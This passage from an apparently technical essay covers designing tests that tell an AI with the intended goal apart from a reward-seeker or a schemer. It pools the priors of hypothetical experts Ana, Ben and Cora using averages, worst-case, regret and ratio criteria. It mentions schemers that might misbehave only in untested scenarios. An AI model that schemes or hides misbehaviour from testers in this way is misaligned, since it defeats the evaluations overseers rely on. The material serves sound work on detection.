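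Those 0.05 bits measure how much one result reveals about which expert is right. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the AI came from a population matching Ana's prior or one matching Ben's. A result on test A would give 0.05 bits of information about the toss. Neither expert would count this as a gain, since each already believes they know which population the AI came from.

This extra term can change which test ranks first. Suppose two new experts both give the reward-seeker 10%, but one gives the remaining 90% to the intended goal and the other gives it to the schemer. Averaging their scores favours test A (0.21 bits, against 0.11 for test B), while averaging their priors favours test B (0.53 bits, against 0.21 for test A). Test B could settle their dispute, but neither expert expects to learn much from it because each is already almost certain of the answer. A developer who doesn't know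 which expert to believe should average the priors, because the averaged prior reflects that uncertainty.

For Ana and Ben, averaging leaves the tests tied for a single run, and giving either expert slightly more weight would break the tie. A second run makes the choice clearer.

| Plan for two runs | Ana's EIG | Ben's EIG | Ana's probability of "intended" if both results are good | Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
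| Two of test A | 0.63 | 0.09 | 97% | 71% |
| One of each | 0.49 | 0.49 | 95% | 95% |
| Two of test B | 0.09 | 0.63 | 71% | 97% |

Running each test once has the highest average score. It is also the only plan in the table where two good results would convince both experts. After two good results on test A, Ben would still think there is a 29% chance that the AI is a schemer.

### Geometric averages

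The tester could instead take the geometric average of the priors. For each hypothesis, the tester multiplies the two experts' probabilities and takes the square root, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. For Ana and Ben this gives 82% to the intended goal and 9% to each rival. The combined prior gives the intended goal a higher probability than either expert does, because they agree on that hypothesis and disagree on the others. Both tests then score 0.19 bits.

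A clear advantage of the geometric average is that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter. Suppose the AI misbehaves on test A. If the tester averages the priors arithmetically and then updates, the reward-seeker hypothesis gets 61%. If Ana and Ben each update and the tester then averages their posteriors arithmetically, it gets 47%. With the geometric average, it gets 47% in either order. The arithmetic results differ because Ana gave the test result a higher probability than Ben did, so updating the averaged prior raises her weight from 50% to 74%.

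The geometric average has a serious drawback for a tester worried about neglected hypotheses, because a very low probability from one expert pulls the average close to zero. If Ana put schemers at one in a million and Ben at 28%, the arithmetic average would be 14% and the geometric average about 0.07%. If Ana said zero, the geometric average would be zero whatever Ben believed.

Akapame and Borkowski (2015), in *A Robust Bayesian Design Criterion for Nonlinear Models*, also use a geometric mean, but of the scores. They propose it for experiments whose planners consult several specialists, and mention a case in which researchers elicited priors from more than 50 clinicians. For each design, the planner computes the score under each of the *n* specialists' priors, multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root.

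Suppose a tester gives test A a share *a* of the runs, and every run is worth as much as the first. Ana's average score per run is then 0.05 + 0.39*a*, and Ben's is 0.44 − 0.39*a*. The arithmetic mean of their scores is 0.24 for any split. The geometric mean is 0.24 for an even split but only 0.15 if every run goes to the same test, so it favours the even split.

### The worst case and regret

A more cautious tester could judge each design by the expert who gains least from it. If only one test can run, A and B tie, since Ben scores A at 0.05 bits and Ana scores B the same. With several runs, splitting them evenly between A and B maximizes the lower of the two experts' averages, and both then get 0.24 bits per run.

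A design's regret for an expert is how far it falls short of the best design under that expert's prior. If every run goes to test A, Ana has no regret and Ben's is 0.39 bits. An even split gives each of them a regret of 0.20 bits, and any other split gives one of them more. The two criteria agree here because Ana's and Ben's priors mirror each other. As in the max-min criterion for hypotheses, the solution implicitly weights the experts, here by one half each.

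A tester with only one run could achieve the same guarantee by tossing a coin to choose between the tests, but the guarantee holds only before the toss. If the toss selects test A, Ben can expect just 0.05 bits. A tester with two runs does better to run each test once.

With larger budgets, Ana and Ben disagree much less about what to do. Over ten runs, an even split gives each of them only about 0.01 bits less than their own favourite plan. When the tests are this strong, they disagree mainly about the first few runs.

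A tester may also want to favour one prior without ignoring the other. DasGupta and Studden (1991), in *Robust Bayesian Experimental Designs in Normal Linear Models*, look for the design that is best under one fixed prior among those that also perform well under a family of other priors. They suggest the method for groups of experts whose opinions differ. In the running example, Ana could choose the best design for her among those that guarantee Ben a certain share of the score he could get from his own favourite.

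| Ben's guaranteed share of his best score | Share of test A | Ana's loss relative to her best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| One quarter | 84% | 14% |
| One half | 56% | 39% |

A modest guarantee requires giving up fairly little. Choosing its size still requires judging how seriously to take Ben, but the size is easier to explain to him than a weight on his prior.

DasGupta and Studden studied linear models with normally distributed errors. For one of their two families of priors, they were surprised to find that a single design was optimal for several problems with different losses. In the running example, by contrast, the preferred test can depend on whether the loss measures information or counts mistakes.

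### Why an experimenter with a sceptical audience randomises

Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, ask why scientists like randomised trials when a Bayesian who cares only about their own beliefs never strictly needs to randomise. Their answer is that experimenters also have to satisfy other people, such as regulators, journal referees and funders, who hold different priors. The experimenter maximises

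λ × (expected payoff under own prior) + (1 − λ) × (lowest expected payoff under any audience member's prior)

The weight λ measures how much the experimenter cares about their own opinion. The payoff comes from a later decision about whether to give a treatment to the whole population.

The same formula, applied to EIG, lets Ana weigh her own prior against an audience that includes Ben. If λ is above one half, she should give every run to test A, because each extra run adds more to the total through her prior than it subtracts through Ben's. If λ is below one half, she should split the runs evenly. Her choice changes abruptly because both parts of the formula are linear in the share of runs given to test A.

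Banerjee and colleagues' main result is about a different problem, choosing which participants receive the treatment. Any fixed rule for picking the treatment group leaves one of the two options, treatment or no treatment, untried on some group containing half the participants. An audience member could believe that this option is equally likely to work on all members of that group or on none, and that everything else succeeds half the time.

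This person learns nothing relevant from the experiment. If they knew how the untried option worked on that group, they could expect a success rate of 5/8 from the better policy, but without that knowledge they can expect only 1/2. Recruiting more participants doesn't reduce this loss of 1/8, provided that the number of types of people grows with the sample.

With randomisation, no audience member can have a fixed suspicion that matches the gaps in the experiment. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the loss from a standard randomised trial shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, even for the most hostile audience member. A fixed design is usually better when the sample is small and the experimenter puts enough weight on their own opinion.

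If an auditor can run only half of the available scenarios, a reader may suspect that the AI misbehaves in exactly the ones left out. Choosing the scenarios at random addresses that suspicion, but not the worry that none of the available scenarios would expose a schemer.

Banerjee and colleagues also consider experimenters who draw several random assignments and keep the one whose groups look most alike. This makes the experiment more informative from the experimenter's point of view but weakens the guarantee to the audience, though only very slowly as the number of draws grows. Keeping the best of a fixed number of draws is safer than redrawing until the groups meet a fixed standard, because redrawing that way can determine the assignment almost completely.

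### When one member is nearly certain

The audience model needs a limit on pessimism. If an audience member were sure that both the treatment and its absence would fail, the worst case would be the same for every experiment. Banerjee and colleagues rule out such members by assumption, and show that they can drop the assumption if the experimenter minimises regret, because someone who expects to fail either way has nothing to regret. Che and colleagues prefer regret for a similar reason, because it penalises ignoring data that could have been informative.

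A panel member can cause trouble without being completely certain. Suppose Cora replaces Ben on the panel. Her prior is 0.989/0.001/0.010, so she is almost sure that the AI has the intended goal, and she scores test A at 0.003 bits and test B at 0.025. Her scores are lower than Ana's for every split of the runs, so the plain worst-case criterion counts only hers and assigns all the runs to test B. Ana loses 0.39 bits per run, while Cora gains about 0.02.

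Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2025), in *Learning What to Learn*, study this problem in economics. A researcher can afford only small experiments and has to combine them with older evidence that may be biased. Readers have different priors about how biased the older evidence is, and the researcher doesn't know those priors when choosing the experiment. In their application, they estimate how cash transfers affect schooling in Kenya, using evidence from a programme in Mexico.

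For readers who expect a bias of size B or less, the worst-case error of a design with a given way of combining the evidence is

α + B² × β

where α is the variance and β measures how much the conclusion depends on the older evidence. Take two invented designs. Design 1 has α = 4 and β = 1, and design 2 has α = 1 and β = 1.21. Design 2 is much more precise and only slightly more exposed to bias. If the researcher guards against every possible B, however, the most sceptical readers decide the matter, because for a large enough B the second term outweighs everything else. The plain worst case therefore favours design 1. So does the worst difference from the best design, because design 2's shortfall grows without limit as B grows.

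Epanomeritakis and Viviano divide each design's error by the smallest error any design could achieve for the same B, then choose the design whose worst ratio is lowest. Design 1's worst ratio is 4, for readers who expect no bias. Design 2's approaches 1.21, for extreme sceptics, so design 2 is the better choice by this criterion. Using the ratio lets the researcher include very sceptical readers without letting them determine the choice of design. In the earlier *Minimizing Weighted Mean of Inefficiency for Robust Designs* (2008), Seo likewise looks for designs that stay relatively efficient under every plausible prior.

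There are two ways to apply a ratio to Ana and Cora. One divides the information each expert gains by the most they could gain. The other, which is closer to Epanomeritakis and Viviano's criterion, divides each expert's remaining uncertainty by the least they could have left.

| Criterion | Share of test A, panel of Ana and Ben | Share of test A, panel of Ana and Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores | Any | 100% |
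| Plain worst case | 50% | 0% |
| Worst difference from best (regret) | 50% | 95% |
| Worst share of best possible gain | 50% | 50% |
| Worst ratio of remaining uncertainty | 50% | 68% |

Every criterion accepts an even split for Ana and Ben, but when Cora takes Ben's place, test A's share of the runs ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the criterion. Cora has almost no effect on regret measured as a difference, because she expects to learn almost nothing and so can't lose much. The two ratios give her more influence. If she thought both rivals a hundred times less probable, the share-of-gain ratio would still give her half of the runs, while the ratio of remaining uncertainty would raise test A's share from 68% to 81%.

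The ratio of remaining uncertainty seems the most reasonable of the five for this panel. It lets Cora's opinion affect the design, but less as she becomes more certain. If she is completely certain, the ratio is undefined because she has no uncertainty to start with. The tester would then have to leave her out of the calculation, which does her no harm because she expects to learn nothing from any test.

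### Who belongs on the panel

Combining experts' priors moves much of the problem of choosing a prior into the choice of experts. Averages depend on how many people hold each view. A panel with nine people who think like Ana and one who thinks like Ben has an average schemer probability of 4.6%, so test A comes first. The worst-case and regret criteria depend only on which views are present, so they still give an even split. This means that one person with unusual beliefs can dominate a worst case, however large the panel is.

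Field's survey suggests that who is recruited to a panel could strongly affect its view of AI goals before it examines any system. Asked to rate on a five-point scale how much they agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, safety researchers averaged 2.57 and people in industry 3.50. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, while the safety researchers knew somewhat less than others about the harder machine-learning concepts. Safety researchers were only about 9% of the sample, so their average is sensitive to individual answers.

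There can also be fewer independent opinions than experts. Carlsmith thinks some version of the counting argument lies behind most of the other arguments for expecting schemers. Ten experts who all rely on it have closer to one independent opinion than ten, and if someone refuted the argument, all ten should change their minds. The tester could ask experts for their reasons as well as their priors, and then weight each line of argument instead of each person.

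Leaving out everyone with an extreme prior would be a mistake when most people think the hypothesis is improbable. Ben's 28% looks extreme beside nine colleagues who say 2%, but only his view would lead to a test for schemers. It is more useful to ask whether a member can explain what evidence would change their mind, and whether they are answering the same question as the others. Someone who puts schemers at 1% because they expect developers to prevent scheming may agree entirely with someone who says 20% for a system trained without precautions.

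The tester can also remove each panel member in turn and recompute the design. For a panel of Ana, Ben and Cora, the plain worst-case criterion assigns every run to test B. Without Cora, who is nearly certain which hypothesis is true, it splits the runs evenly, so the design depends on whether she is on the panel. Regret measured as a difference gives an even split with or without her. Reporting these results alongside the chosen design lets readers who would have picked a different panel see whether their choice would have changed the tests.
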